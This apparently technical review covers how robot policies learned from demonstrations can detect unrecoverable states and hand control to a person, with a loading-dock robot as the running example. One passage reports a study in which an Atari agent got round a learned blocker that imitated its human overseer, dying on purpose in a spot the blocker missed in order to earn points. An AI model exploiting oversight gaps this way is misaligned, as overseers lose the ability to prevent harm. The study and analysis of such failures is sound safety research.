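The agent calls for help when the classifier's estimated probability that the state is reversible falls below 0.5. Xie and colleagues warn of false positives, which are stuck states that the classifier labels as reversible. These can occur when the agent doesn't meet any irreversible states until late in training, and they can delay the call for help considerably. In the maze, the classifier also marked some reversible areas as stuck, but this did no harm because they were away from the route and the agent didn't need to go there.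 The owner of a dock should accept many errors of this kind to avoid missing one stuck state.

PAINT's biggest limitation for the dock is that a call for help is correct only once the robot is stuck. The agent learns to avoid such states, but only by entering them first, and it needed 80 resets in the mug task and 124 in the peg task. After detecting that it was stuck, it moved at random for several hundred steps to collect more varied examples.

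Showing camera images to a large pretrained model may not be enough to replace labels. *REVERSAL-BENCH* tested Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model that answers questions about images, and found that it had almost no ability to recognise irreversible states when asked directly. A simple linear classifier fitted to pretrained visual features was accurate, so the features contain the relevant information. However, detectors trained on one family of manipulation tasks failed on others, because failures look different from task to task. Newer models may do better when asked directly, but a designer would have to test them on the intended task.

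### RECON: can this policy get back?

Two methods from 2026 estimate where one particular policy can recover. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, introduce RECON, which uses a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions. To score a state, RECON runs the current policy forward from it for five steps inside the world model. Another network, trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, rates how expert-like each step is. If D is the best rating over the last three steps and δ is the policy's usual rating, the recoverability score is

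G = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D − δ) / 0.05)).

The score is 0.5 if the policy gets back to its usual standard, and about 0.02 if it falls short by 0.2.

RECON uses this score to decide where to collect data. In a trip of 500 steps, a separate exploring policy takes 150 of them. Its reward is highest in states that the world model predicts poorly but from which the main policy should be able to recover.

Chen and colleagues tested the score in a simulated maze called PointMaze by checking whether the policy got back to the expert's route within 15 steps. The score correlated strongly with recovery, and looking further ahead made it more accurate. The extra data also improved the policy, which reached the goal in 100% of attempts, compared with 41% for the closest earlier method.

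These results are encouraging for errors that only waste time, since a policy that fails to recover in PointMaze is just pressed against a wall. On the dock, five steps would last half a second. The score also depends on how accurately the world model predicts what lies beyond the edge, and a model trained only on trips that stayed on the dock might well predict that the concrete continues.

### TAIL-Safe: where does the policy still succeed?

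Ahmed and Begum map the states from which a trained cloned policy can still complete its task. They cloned policies for a robot arm from 45 demonstrations each of two tasks, picking a particular sweet out of a cluttered scene and putting an object in a bowl. They then built a simulated copy of the scene from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran each policy there about 500 times, moving objects by up to 5 cm, turning them by up to 30° and adding noise to the policy. About 40% of the runs failed.

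Each moment of a run gets a score, h, which combines three things: whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A second network learns a long-term value, Q, from targets calculated backwards from the end of the run:

Q(now) = min[ h(now), 0.99 × Q(next) ],

where the final value is +1 for success and −1 for failure. Because the formula takes a minimum instead of a sum, good moments can't make up for a later disaster. A failure 50 steps ahead gives a value of −0.6 or lower, however good the present looks. States with a value of zero or more count as safe.

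This is the right structure for finding states that are already unrecoverable before anything has visibly gone wrong. Where h's value looked fine but the run later failed, Q separated safe from unsafe states about three times as well as h did. Ahmed and Begum also tested disagreement among five separately trained copies of the policy, a common warning sign. It scored 0.525, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

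On held-out data, the method classified 0.84% of unsafe states as safe and 1.58% of safe states as unsafe. When it also corrected the actions it flagged, the success rate under these disturbances rose from 20–25% to 100% on both tasks, in 200 simulated and 50 real attempts at each. With only 50 real attempts per task, the true failure rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence.

The map is valid only within the tested limits of 5 cm and 30°, and it does not adapt to new kinds of disturbance. The simulated copy also slightly overestimated success, predicting it for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Ahmed and Begum suspect that the map marks too many states as recoverable near the moment of contact, where a gripper is most likely to break something.

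### The examples nobody wants to collect

Ahmed and Begum used a simulated copy because a classifier needs examples of the unrecoverable states it is meant to help prevent. The other learned methods have the same problem. PAINT's agent had to get stuck, and Grinsztajn and colleagues' filter needed an earlier agent to spoil the grass.

*Rewind-IL* (2026) partly avoids the problem by setting its alarm threshold from successful runs alone. But such an alarm detects unfamiliar behaviour rather than unrecoverable states. It might go off for an unusual but harmless pallet and miss a robot that looks normal but is going slightly too fast to stop.

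*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) instead works outwards from known states. A program learns to push a humanoid robot into states where the recoverability estimate is uncertain, but which are at most slightly past the point of recovery. The system then runs the robot's balancing policy from those states, adds the results to its data and repeats until it finds few new states. The finished monitor triggers the balancing policy when the estimated danger or the uncertainty is too high. A dock designer could copy this rule and treat every untested state as unrecoverable until there is evidence that it isn't.

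Engineers could also stage the accident somewhere harmless. They could paint a line across a yard paved with the same concrete as the dock and count every crossing as a fall. The robot could cross the line a hundred times in an afternoon, and the recordings would show how its real wheels and brakes behave. They would not show what a real drop looks like to the camera, so those images would still have to come from the simulator.

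### The point of no return for each responder

A map of lost states shows where the robot must not be, but somebody or something has to act before it gets there. Suppose the robot heads straight for the edge at speed v. The responder takes t seconds to apply the brake, which then slows the robot at a rate a. The distance the robot needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 1 m/s, with braking at 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.25 m to stop. An automatic brake that checks the distance every 0.1 s may have checked just before the robot crossed the limit, which adds up to 0.10 m. The brake's point of no return is therefore 0.35 m from the edge, measured from the front wheels. If a person needs 3 s to notice, decide and press the stop button, the robot travels 3 m before it starts braking, so the person's point of no return is 3.25 m from the edge. Between 3.25 m and 0.35 m, only the automatic brake can stop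 the robot in time.

The recoverability parameter μ doesn't reflect this difference, because it is defined for an expert who takes over immediately. With no delay, the driver's point of no return would also be 0.25 m.

Car engineers make the same calculation in units of time. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines the time to manoeuvre as the latest moment when a given manoeuvre, such as braking or steering, can still avoid a collision. The time to react is the latest of these moments across all the manoeuvres considered. On the dock, braking can start later than turning, because turning parallel to the edge with the same grip would take more distance (0.5 m). If the robot is 4 m from the edge, braking has to start within 3.75 s, so a person who needs 3 s to brake must get the alarm within 0.75 s.

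The same test applies to a monitor's warning time. Ahmed and Begum report two figures for how far ahead their method detects a failure, 410 ms and 23 ms. At 1 m/s, the dock robot travels 41 cm in 410 ms, which is just enough for the automatic brake, but only about 2 cm in 23 ms, which is too little. Both warnings are too short for a person to act on.

### Why the map goes out of date

The following distances are for the same robot under different conditions. The heavy load doubles the total mass without changing the braking force, and the wet surface reduces deceleration to 0.5 m/s².

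| Conditions | Automatic brake | Person who needs 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s, dry, normal load | 0.35 m | 3.25 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.11 m | 1.56 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.20 m | 7.00 m |
| 1 m/s, heavy load | 0.60 m | 3.50 m |
| 1 m/s, wet surface | 1.10 m | 4.00 m |

A wet surface more than triples the distance the brake needs to stop the robot but adds less than a quarter to the distance a person needs, so no fixed safety factor converts one map into the other. Speed matters most for the person. On a dock 6 m wide, a person could not stop a robot heading for the edge at 2 m/s in time, wherever on the dock it was.

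Heading also matters, because a robot drifting towards the edge at an angle of 10° to it gets only 0.56 m closer while travelling 3.25 m. The map therefore has to cover combinations of position, heading and speed, and a line painted on the floor shows only the worst case.

Learned maps also have to be redone when conditions change, because the policy itself may become worse at recovering. Chen and colleagues' PointMaze policy, which always succeeded under normal conditions, succeeded only 47% of the time across tests that included sudden pushes, weakened actions and changes in mass and friction. In a simulated hopping task, delaying the policy's actions by one or two steps reduced its average score from 909 to 596.

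*The Safety Shell* (2023), a design for automated cars, recalculates the last safe moment to intervene as the car drives. For each planned path, it finds how long the car can continue before even an escape manoeuvre at the limit of the car's abilities would leave the risk too high. The dock robot could do the same using its measured speed and load. The surface is harder to measure, and a robot that can't detect wet concrete would start braking 0.35 m from the edge when it needed 1.10 m.

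## What can be learned while the policy only watches and predicts

While the driver steers every trip, the cloned policy can't take the robot over the edge. Engineers can use this period to check the policy's predictions and collect recordings that prepare it for mistakes it hasn't made yet. Neither directly shows how the robot will behave once the policy is in control.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, or shadow mode, the system logs the policy's proposed action at every decision while the driver steers. The policy can also predict an outcome, such as the robot's distance from the edge one second later.

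A bad score is strong evidence that the policy isn't ready, for instance when it keeps turning towards the edge where the driver goes straight. Engineers can also learn whether the policy responds within 0.1 s and where on the route it disagrees with the driver most, which an overall average can hide. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which uses a driving simulator, turns made up only 5–6% of the data, and late in training the error on left turns was still about 2.6 times the error on straight road. Some disagreements are harmless; for example, a driver can pass a pallet on either side. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this among the reasons such scores differ from real performance.

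A good score is weak evidence, because the driver's actions produced every state. Suppose the policy predicts a turn 1° too far towards the edge at every decision. In shadow running, the robot follows the driver and stays in the middle of the dock, so the engineer sees a steady disagreement of 1° and could mistake it for noise. If the same error persisted with the policy in control, the robot would turn 10° per second and go from the middle of a 6 m dock to the edge in about six seconds.

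Outcome predictions have a similar problem. The robot executes the driver's action, so the recorded outcome is the result of that action. When the policy would have acted differently, nobody can check what would have happened, and those are the decisions the engineer most needs to know about.

If the actions come from a short list, such as left, straight and right, shadow running can properly measure how many trips pass without any disagreement. The policy would have driven those trips exactly as the driver did. At one disagreement in 1,000 decisions, they make up about 82% of trips. The other 18% contain at least one disagreement, and the recordings don't show what the policy would have done next.

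When actions are continuous, the rate of exact matches is no longer a useful measure, because a policy almost never matches a steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* gives a case where the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n training examples, but the chance of an exact match remains zero. Foster and colleagues' encouraging guarantee for cloning relies on exact matches.

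### How well prediction error forecasts performance

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball with a cheap robot arm and drop it in a basket. Cowling scored 82 trained models on 25 demonstrations kept out of training, then compared the scores with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm. The kind of policy with the lowest prediction error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

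Among models trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower prediction error generally performed worse. This is partly because Cowling scored some policies over longer stretches of future actions than others. But two kinds of policy scored over the same length, SmolVLA and π0.5, had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and very different success rates (38% and 73%).

Nearly all of that difference came from attempts in which the arm never left its starting position. When the arm started, the two success rates were 71% and 73%. No held-out demonstration can contain a failure to start, because the demonstrator always moved. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations had errors within about 1% of each other, but the arm started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of ten attempts. An arm that never starts is harmless, but a dangerous failure could be missing from the demonstrations in the same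 way.

Driving studies have found similar gaps between prediction error and driving performance. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models in a simulator. A model's squared steering error correlated only weakly with its success rate (0.39 in magnitude, where 1 would be perfect). Two models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a large, brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average. In *Lao Siji* (2026), a driving system trained for longer on recordings had the lowest prediction error in its group but also added the most at-fault failures.

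Codevilla and colleagues tried several other ways of scoring the same recordings. Adding up errors over successive decisions didn't help, although it should expose a persistent bias. Changing the recordings helped more. The correlation rose to 0.54 when they included trips with random steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when they also used cameras facing 30° to either side. Those cameras show roughly what the car would see if it were pointing the wrong way.

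### How a small error can grow in a stable system

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* proves that a policy can copy the expert closely on the expert's trips and still move away from them exponentially fast once it is in control, even if the system is stable. Stable here means that the effect of any small push dies away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it.

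The argument uses two systems, A and B, each with its own expert. The experts demonstrate movement along a line and never drift sideways in the recordings. On the line, both systems and both experts behave identically, so the learner can't tell which system it has. The experts would react to drift in opposite ways, and each expert's reaction would increase the drift in the other system.

Both systems settle if left alone, but that does not make it safe to ignore the drift. In system A, drift settles only because movement along the line pushes it back, and a policy that copies either expert's demonstrated actions cancels that push.

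Suppose the policy responds to a drift of x with a correction of a times x. For one choice of the paper's constants, each decision multiplies the drift's size by |1.5 + a| in system A and by |a − 0.875| in system B.

| Policy's reaction to drift | a | Factor in A | Factor in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as expert A | −1.5 | 0 | 2.375 |
| None | 0 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| Best compromise | −0.3125 | 1.1875 | 1.1875 |
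| Same as expert B | 0.875 | 2.375 | 0 |

Drift grows whenever the factor is above 1. The two factors add up to at least 2.375, so no choice of a keeps both below 1. Even with the best compromise, drift grows about 31-fold in 20 decisions. An ordinary learning error elsewhere in the task is enough to start the drift.

The full theorem covers non-linear systems. It shows that, for some tasks, the error in use grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's trips, up to a fixed ceiling, where H is the number of decisions. For 200 decisions, 1.05^H is about 17,000. In a simulation of such a task, the policy performed worse in use as training continued, even though its validation loss fell, and random actions did better than every trained policy.

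This is a worst case that depends on two conditions. The policy must be simple, meaning that it is smooth, has no memory and adds the same randomness in every state. The learner must also not know how the system responds to actions, since otherwise it could consider only policies that keep the system stable. An engineer can measure how a wheeled robot responds to steering, so the result is less worrying for the dock than for a robot pulling on living tissue. But the paper proves that if the system isn't stable when left alone, there are tasks in which no method can avoid exponential growth using only the expert's recordings.

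### Executing several actions before looking again

In the example with systems A and B, a policy that alternated between the two experts' reactions would remove the drift within two decisions in either system. The theorem does not apply to this policy because its action depends on the time as well as the state. For the same reason, the theorem does not apply to action chunking, the practice of executing several actions per observation.

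Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking can keep a policy's error in use within a constant multiple of its error on the expert's trips, however long the task. The system must be stable when left alone, so that a disturbance can die away before the policy reacts to it. The policy must also stabilise the learner's model of the system, though that model may be wrong. The chunks must reach a minimum length, which grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system.

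In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate. Executing the chunks mattered more than predicting them. In a simulated running task, which lacked the stability that chunking requires, chunking severely hurt performance.

Robot arms often get this stability from a low-level controller that moves the hand to a commanded position. A dock robot whose policy sets the steering directly doesn't have this stability. A heading error of 1° persists, and after 10 m the robot is 17 cm off course. Chunking also adds no new states to the recordings, so the states near the edge are still missing.

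### Adding noise while the expert drives

Random disturbances can supply some of the missing states. DART, a method from 2017, adds noise to the expert's commands while the expert performs the task, so the recordings show the expert correcting small deviations. The noise is tuned to resemble the learned policy's errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simpler version, with random noise of a fixed size and a single round of data collection, can be enough.

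The robot executes the noisy action, but the system has to record the action the expert intended. Training on the noisy actions was catastrophic in the running task. Some trips also need to be free of noise, because noise shifts the robot's path, and a policy trained only on shifted paths can keep an error that more data won't remove. Zhang and colleagues' main guarantee uses an equal mixture of noisy and noise-free trips. The policy's error in use is then at most proportional to T times its error on the mixed recordings, where T is the number of decisions, so it no longer grows exponentially.

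The method works because the policy's errors and the noise enter the system through the same motors. The noise therefore moves the robot furthest in the directions where the policy's errors would grow fastest. In the running task, the resulting policy performed about as well as one trained with DAgger, even though no learned policy acted during data collection.

The recordings still cover only states near the expert's trips. The proof assumes that the expert can recover from small disturbances and that the system responds smoothly, but a robot stops responding smoothly when a wheel goes over the edge. On a real dock, the noise also moves the robot, so the engineer would have to turn it off well before the driver's point of no return, and the recordings would miss the states closest to the edge. Zhang and colleagues accept that plain noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous tasks, and it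 would also be unsuitable during a surgical cut.

Noise made Codevilla and colleagues' recordings better at predicting a policy's performance in testing, but its effect on training was mixed. With one camera, models trained with noise succeeded in 5 of 25 trials in an unfamiliar town, compared with 1 for models trained without it. With three cameras, they succeeded in 1 trial, compared with 2 without noise. These counts are too small to show whether noise helps training. The dock's owner could still run the policy in shadow on noisy trips and look separately at its predictions just after each disturbance.

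### Demonstrating recoveries on purpose

Demonstrators can also start from a mistake, as they did for the gallbladder robot. An engineer could park the dock robot 1 m from the edge, facing outwards, and have the driver bring it slowly back to the middle. These demonstrations cover states much further from the usual route than noise can safely reach, and the engineer can use the map of unrecoverable states to choose where they start.

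The training data should begin once the robot is in the bad position, or the policy may also learn to drive there. Policies readily copy behavior that nobody meant to teach. In Cowling's study, the demonstrators paused before moving. Removing those pauses from the training data raised one kind of policy's success rate from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, but the prediction scores gave no indication of this improvement.

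Staged recoveries cover only the mistakes that somebody thinks of. A policy may encounter a combination of bad heading, heavy load and wet surface that no demonstrator tried.

### Using a simulator instead of asking the expert again

In ALICE, Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to correct for distribution shift without further help from the expert.

1. The engineer trains a policy on the expert's recordings.
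2. The policy acts in the simulator, which shows which states it reaches.
3. The system estimates how much more often the policy reaches each recorded state than the expert did.
4. The engineer retrains the policy, using these ratios as weights for the recorded examples, and returns to step 2.

If the driver spent 1% of the time within 2 m of the edge and the policy spends 10% of its time there, the driver's examples from that area count ten times as much. A model that can't copy the driver everywhere then learns to copy them best where it will actually be.

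Let C be the largest of these ratios, ε the error rate and u the recoverability parameter. Over T decisions, plain cloning adds a cost of at most TCuε. ALICE adds at most Tu(ε + γ), where γ is the error in the estimated ratios. With 200 decisions, an error rate of 0.001, C = 10 and mistakes that take three decisions to repair (u = 3), the limit is 6 for cloning and 0.6 for ALICE if the ratios are estimated without error.

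If the driver never went within 2 m of the edge, there are no examples there to reweight, and C is infinite. The bound also still contains u, so reweighting doesn't make an unrecoverable mistake any less harmful. Another version matches the expert's next states, which removes the need for overlap but requires that the policy can return to the expert's states in a single decision from wherever it is. The evidence for ALICE is theoretical, because there was little to improve on the benchmarks that plain cloning solved.

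A simulator built from recordings also has gaps. *Lao Siji* describes one made from real drives, in which the other cars repeat their recorded movements. If the policy stops on time but sets off late, the car behind doesn't react and hits it. The human driver's recording doesn't show the right action either, because it comes from a different place and moment in the traffic. On the dock, a simulated worker who repeats a recorded walk won't step aside for the robot.

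### Inferring danger from careful experts

An expert's behaviour can reveal a danger even if the harm never happens. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an expert's goals from their actions. It is hard to tell from ordinary demonstrations whether an expert avoids something because it is slightly unpleasant or because it is disastrous.

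The test is a small grid with a cliff along one side. For each move, the player chooses a direction and a level of carefulness, c. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c). Each extra level halves the chance of a slip but lowers the player's score. The points a player gives up to be careful near the cliff therefore indicate how bad a fall would be. For example, if every slip led to a fall and each level took away 1 point, a player who stopped at level 9 would be treating a fall as a loss of between 512 and 1,024 points.

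A standard method without carefulness found the cliff from 10,000 computer-generated runs but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. With carefulness, ten runs by a human player were enough to show that the penalty was severe, though the estimates varied a lot. The player was one of the researchers and knew the game well.

In the game, the player entered the level of carefulness explicitly. On a dock, an engineer would have to infer it from speed or hesitation, but a driver might slow down for other reasons, such as glare or a fragile load. A driver who never goes near the edge gives no signal there. Experts are careful only about dangers they know of, so if the driver doesn't know that people sometimes stand below the dock, the recordings won't reflect that risk.

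### Predicting a disaster that isn't in the data

A model trained on the driver's trips to predict falls could learn to predict "no fall" every time, and it would be right on all of those trips.

Outcome prediction becomes useful when the model predicts something that varies in safe recordings and engineers use it to calculate when a disaster would happen. Position, speed and braking distance all vary on ordinary trips. Engineers can measure braking distance in the middle of the dock and combine it with the surveyed position of the edge. They can then establish that a robot travelling at 1 m/s, 20 cm from the edge, can't stop in time, without letting one fall.

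NAVSIM, a test for driving systems, uses a similar calculation to check whether the four-second path a policy proposes would hit the recorded traffic or leave the road. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results from a simulator in which the policy drives and the traffic reacts. The correlation was 0.90 across eight systems. They found no significant correlation across seven systems for the older measure, the distance between the policy's path and the human's.

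This supports calculating outcomes instead of only comparing actions, but it is weaker evidence about rare accidents. The simulator's driving score also rewards progress, and NAVSIM's collision measure alone had a correlation of 0.45 with that score. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on the collision measure, which left little variation to learn from. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends treating NAVSIM scores as indirect evidence and adding a test in which the policy acts and its surroundings react.

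The accuracy of a calculated outcome depends on the measurements used to calculate it. For example, predictions based on braking in dry weather can be correct on every recorded trip and still be wrong on the first wet day.

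## Handing control to a person when the policy is unsure

A person usually stands by when a cloned policy first runs, and the designer needs a handover trigger to determine when that person takes control. An automatic trigger consists of a score computed at every decision, a threshold for that score, and a rule for giving control back. Engineers can build all three in an afternoon, but it takes much longer to show that the trigger fires early enough for the person to help.

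### Watching, asking and approving

In the simplest arrangement, a person watches the robot continuously and takes over when something looks wrong, as in HG-DAgger. This needs no score, and the person may notice dangers that nobody thought to program, but it takes up the person's whole attention. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy-IIL*, distinguish watching from steering. They cut the steering to about a tenth by having a second automatic controller supply most of the demonstrations and corrections. A person still has to watch the whole time and step in when the task is about to fail.

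Alternatively, the policy runs alone and the system calls a person when the score crosses the threshold. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compared having robots call for help with having people watch them and decide when to step in. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. When the participants watched and chose when to step in, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks in 350 time steps. When the robots called for help, they completed 9.2, and the participants played a card-matching game between calls. This is good evidence for having robots call for help, but it comes from a task where they can wait for it, since a ring wedged against a peg will still be there when the person arrives.

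In the strictest of the three arrangements, a person approves each action before the robot executes it. The other two allow a mistaken action to do harm before a person has approved it.

### What approval costs

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested approval on three Atari games, using agents that learned by trial and error. A person watched a slowed-down game and replaced any action that would have led to a catastrophe, which the researchers had defined for each game. Two of the researchers acted as overseers. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the overseers' decisions took over. The researchers first set the threshold of this "blocker" so low that it blocked far too much, then raised it until the agent could learn the game.

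In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with oversight mastered the game or played it well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game.

Oversight worked less well in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Deaths were rare until about 16 million frames into training, then rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. Dying at the right moment made the game repeat part of the first level, where points were easier to earn. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, so the agent instead went to the top right corner of the screen and waited for its pursuer, the Coyote, in a position that the blocker apparently did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths then fell from one in every 500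 frames to one in every 10,000, which was one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

The failure in Road Runner came from the blocker trained to imitate the human overseer, after the human had stopped supervising. The dock robot's policy is cloned, so training doesn't reward it for finding gaps in a blocker, and it is less likely to exploit one. It could still reach a gap by accident, because a blocker cloned from a person's decisions suffers from distribution shift like any other cloned policy.

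Saunders and colleagues also calculate the overseer's time by multiplying the time per decision, the number of decisions per attempted catastrophe, and the number of examples the blocker needs. For Pong this was 0.8 s × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 decisions, so collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

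On the dock, one decision in 50,000 is a dangerous departure, meaning one that takes the robot over the edge. If a driver had to approve every action, collecting 120 examples of these departures would take 56 days without a break. Each trip would last 160 seconds instead of 20, because the robot would stand still while the driver decided.

Approval therefore works best for tasks with a few very important decisions. In *ASkDAgger*, the robot proposes a whole skill, such as grasping at a marked position, and the person accepts it or shows a better one. A surgeon could similarly approve each clip and cut before the gallbladder robot makes it, and leave the movements in between to the policy.

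Approval also requires that the person can see the danger when approving an action. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. They note that losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. Someone approving one action at a time could approve every step on the way to an unrecoverable state.

### Predicted disagreement

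The remaining triggers let the policy act until a score indicates trouble. In SafeDAgger, the score comes from a second neural network that predicts whether the policy is about to disagree with the expert. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested it in a racing simulator, where steering ranges from −1 to 1 and a difference of more than 0.05 counted as disagreement. When the network predicted disagreement, the expert drove. With this trigger, a policy cloned only from recordings completed its test laps perfectly. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

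The second network only has to predict whether the policy is likely to make a mistake, which Zhang and Cho suggest is easier to learn than what the expert would do. In their examples, the network had apparently learned to flag the policy as unreliable near other cars and in sharp curves.

But disagreement with the expert is a poor measure of danger. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot gripper, which can take many paths through empty air but needs precision when it closes on an object. Zhang and Cho also left the brake out of their measure, so a policy that steered correctly towards a stationary car but failed to brake would have counted as agreeing with the expert.

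### Ensemble variance

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses a score called doubt, which is the variance of the actions proposed by five or ten neural networks trained on the same task. The networks tend to agree near their training examples and disagree elsewhere.

The full rule lets the policy act only if doubt is below one threshold and the policy's action differs from the expert's by no more than a second threshold. Comparing the two actions is easy if the expert is a program. A human expert would have to supply an action whenever doubt was low, which amounts to driving the robot continuously, so only the doubt test is useful for deciding when to call a person.

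Measuring the policy's uncertainty also worked better than comparing its actions with the expert's. In a pendulum-stabilising task, the policy and the expert sometimes agreed by chance in dangerous states, and the comparison test let the policy act there. The uncertainty test kept the policy near states it had seen in training.

Menda and colleagues assume that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones, because experts keep away from danger. This holds for the dock driver, who keeps away from the edge. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that it fails at bottlenecks where the expert has to work close to danger, as a surgeon has to work close to the bile duct in every operation. The networks can also all make the same mistake, as the copies of Ahmed and Begum's policy often did.

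### Novelty plus risk

ThriftyDAgger adds a measure to detect danger in familiar states. Hoque and colleagues train a network to estimate Q, the chance that the policy will complete the task from the current state, with a discount for taking longer. They define risk as 1 − Q. The system calls a person if either the ensemble variance or the risk exceeds its threshold.

Control returns to the policy only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for the states the policy has visited. This condition is stricter than the one for leaving the policy in control, which prevents control from switching back and forth.

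With a person available to take over, the trained policy completed the peg task in all 20 attempts. It completed 18 when the researchers removed the risk measure and 12 when they removed the novelty measure, so the two catch different failures. With only 20 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

ThriftyDAgger defines risk as the chance that the robot won't finish its task. A robot stalled in the middle of the dock and a robot about to go over the edge both have a low chance of finishing, but only the second needs a person within seconds. A designer using this method for the dock should train the risk network to predict falls.

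### AIM's learned intervention function

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train the trigger to imitate the expert's decisions about when to step in. Their method, AIM, starts with one or two trips on which the expert watches and intervenes. It then learns a value for each combination of state and action. In states where the expert has acted, training pushes the value of the expert's action towards −1 and, if the policy's action differs enough from the expert's, pushes the value of the policy's action towards +1. Another training term passes high values back to earlier states, so that the trigger can fire before the mistake. The values fall as the policy learns to match the expert.

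Cai and colleagues compare AIM with ensemble variance at two moments in simulated traffic. In one, the car ahead suddenly turned right. The expert judged that the policy needed help, but the variance stayed below its threshold and only AIM triggered a request. In the other, a more skilled policy was taking a curve competently when the variance triggered a needless request. The sudden turn is the more worrying case. All the networks in an ensemble can agree on driving straight ahead when none has learned to expect the other car's manoeuvre.

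Two selected moments are weak evidence, but AIM also did better in the broader tests. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention, and the trained policy then acted alone.

| Method | Success in driving | Success in the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble variance | 60% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 42% |
| AIM | 82% | 63% |
| The expert itself | 84% | 78% |

In the grid world, where the agent has to open doors on its way through four rooms, AIM needed about 400 of the 2,000 steps. The paper's abstract reports a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency, but the main results don't show how this figure was calculated. The driving success rate was about 41% higher in relative terms. But the expert controlled 24% of AIM's driving steps and 21% of ThriftyDAgger's, so the gain in driving came from what the policy learned from each handover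 rather than from fewer handovers.

The experts in these tests were neural networks, which took over instantly and had no lapses in attention. The success rates also measure how the policy performed after training, not how many crashes the handovers themselves prevented.

### MoE-DAgger's router entropy

*MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a real robot arm and human corrections. The arm had to reach into a shelf, push a cube past a line, withdraw and return. The policy has a separate part for each of five phases of this task, and a router sets how much weight each part gets. Entropy measures how widely the router spreads the weight, on a scale from 0 to 1.

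High entropy can be a sign of confusion, but it also occurs whenever the arm moves normally from one phase to the next. If the router gives a weight of 0.475 to each of two phases and divides the rest equally among the others, the entropy is 0.567, whether the two phases are approaching the shelf and entering it or approaching the shelf and going home.

MoE-DAgger therefore ignores high entropy for up to 1.5 seconds if the weight is moving from the current phase to the next. Otherwise, the system calls for help in any of these cases:

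- the average entropy stays above the threshold for five decisions in a row, or 0.25 seconds
- a transition has not finished within 1.5 seconds
- the router favours an earlier phase for three decisions in a row

To test the timing, Heo and colleagues replayed several triggers on 100 recorded runs in which nobody had intervened. They marked a critical window in each of the 65 runs that had failed and adjusted each trigger to select the same number of runs. Between 80% and 83% of MoE-DAgger's first alarms fell in the critical window of a failed run, compared with 60–63% for ensemble disagreement. Without the exception for normal transitions, all 100 runs set off an alarm, but only one run's first alarm fell in a critical window.

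These percentages measure what share of alarms were useful. A dock owner would care more about what share of failures got a useful alarm. At the threshold the researchers used on the robot, the first alarm came in the critical window for 46 of the 65 failures, or about 71%. Even in those cases, a person might not have been able to save the run.

### How the researchers set their thresholds

| Trigger | Threshold | Expert in the tests |
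|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho | Roughly 20% of the first training examples count as unsafe | A rule-based program |
| EnsembleDAgger, Menda and colleagues | A range of values, with no method for choosing one | Programs |
| ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues | The top 1% of past novelty scores and the top 1% of past risk scores | People |
| AIM, Cai and colleagues | The top 5% of scores in states where the policy acted | Neural networks |
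| MoE-DAgger, Heo and colleagues | At least one alarm in half of 20 trial runs | People |

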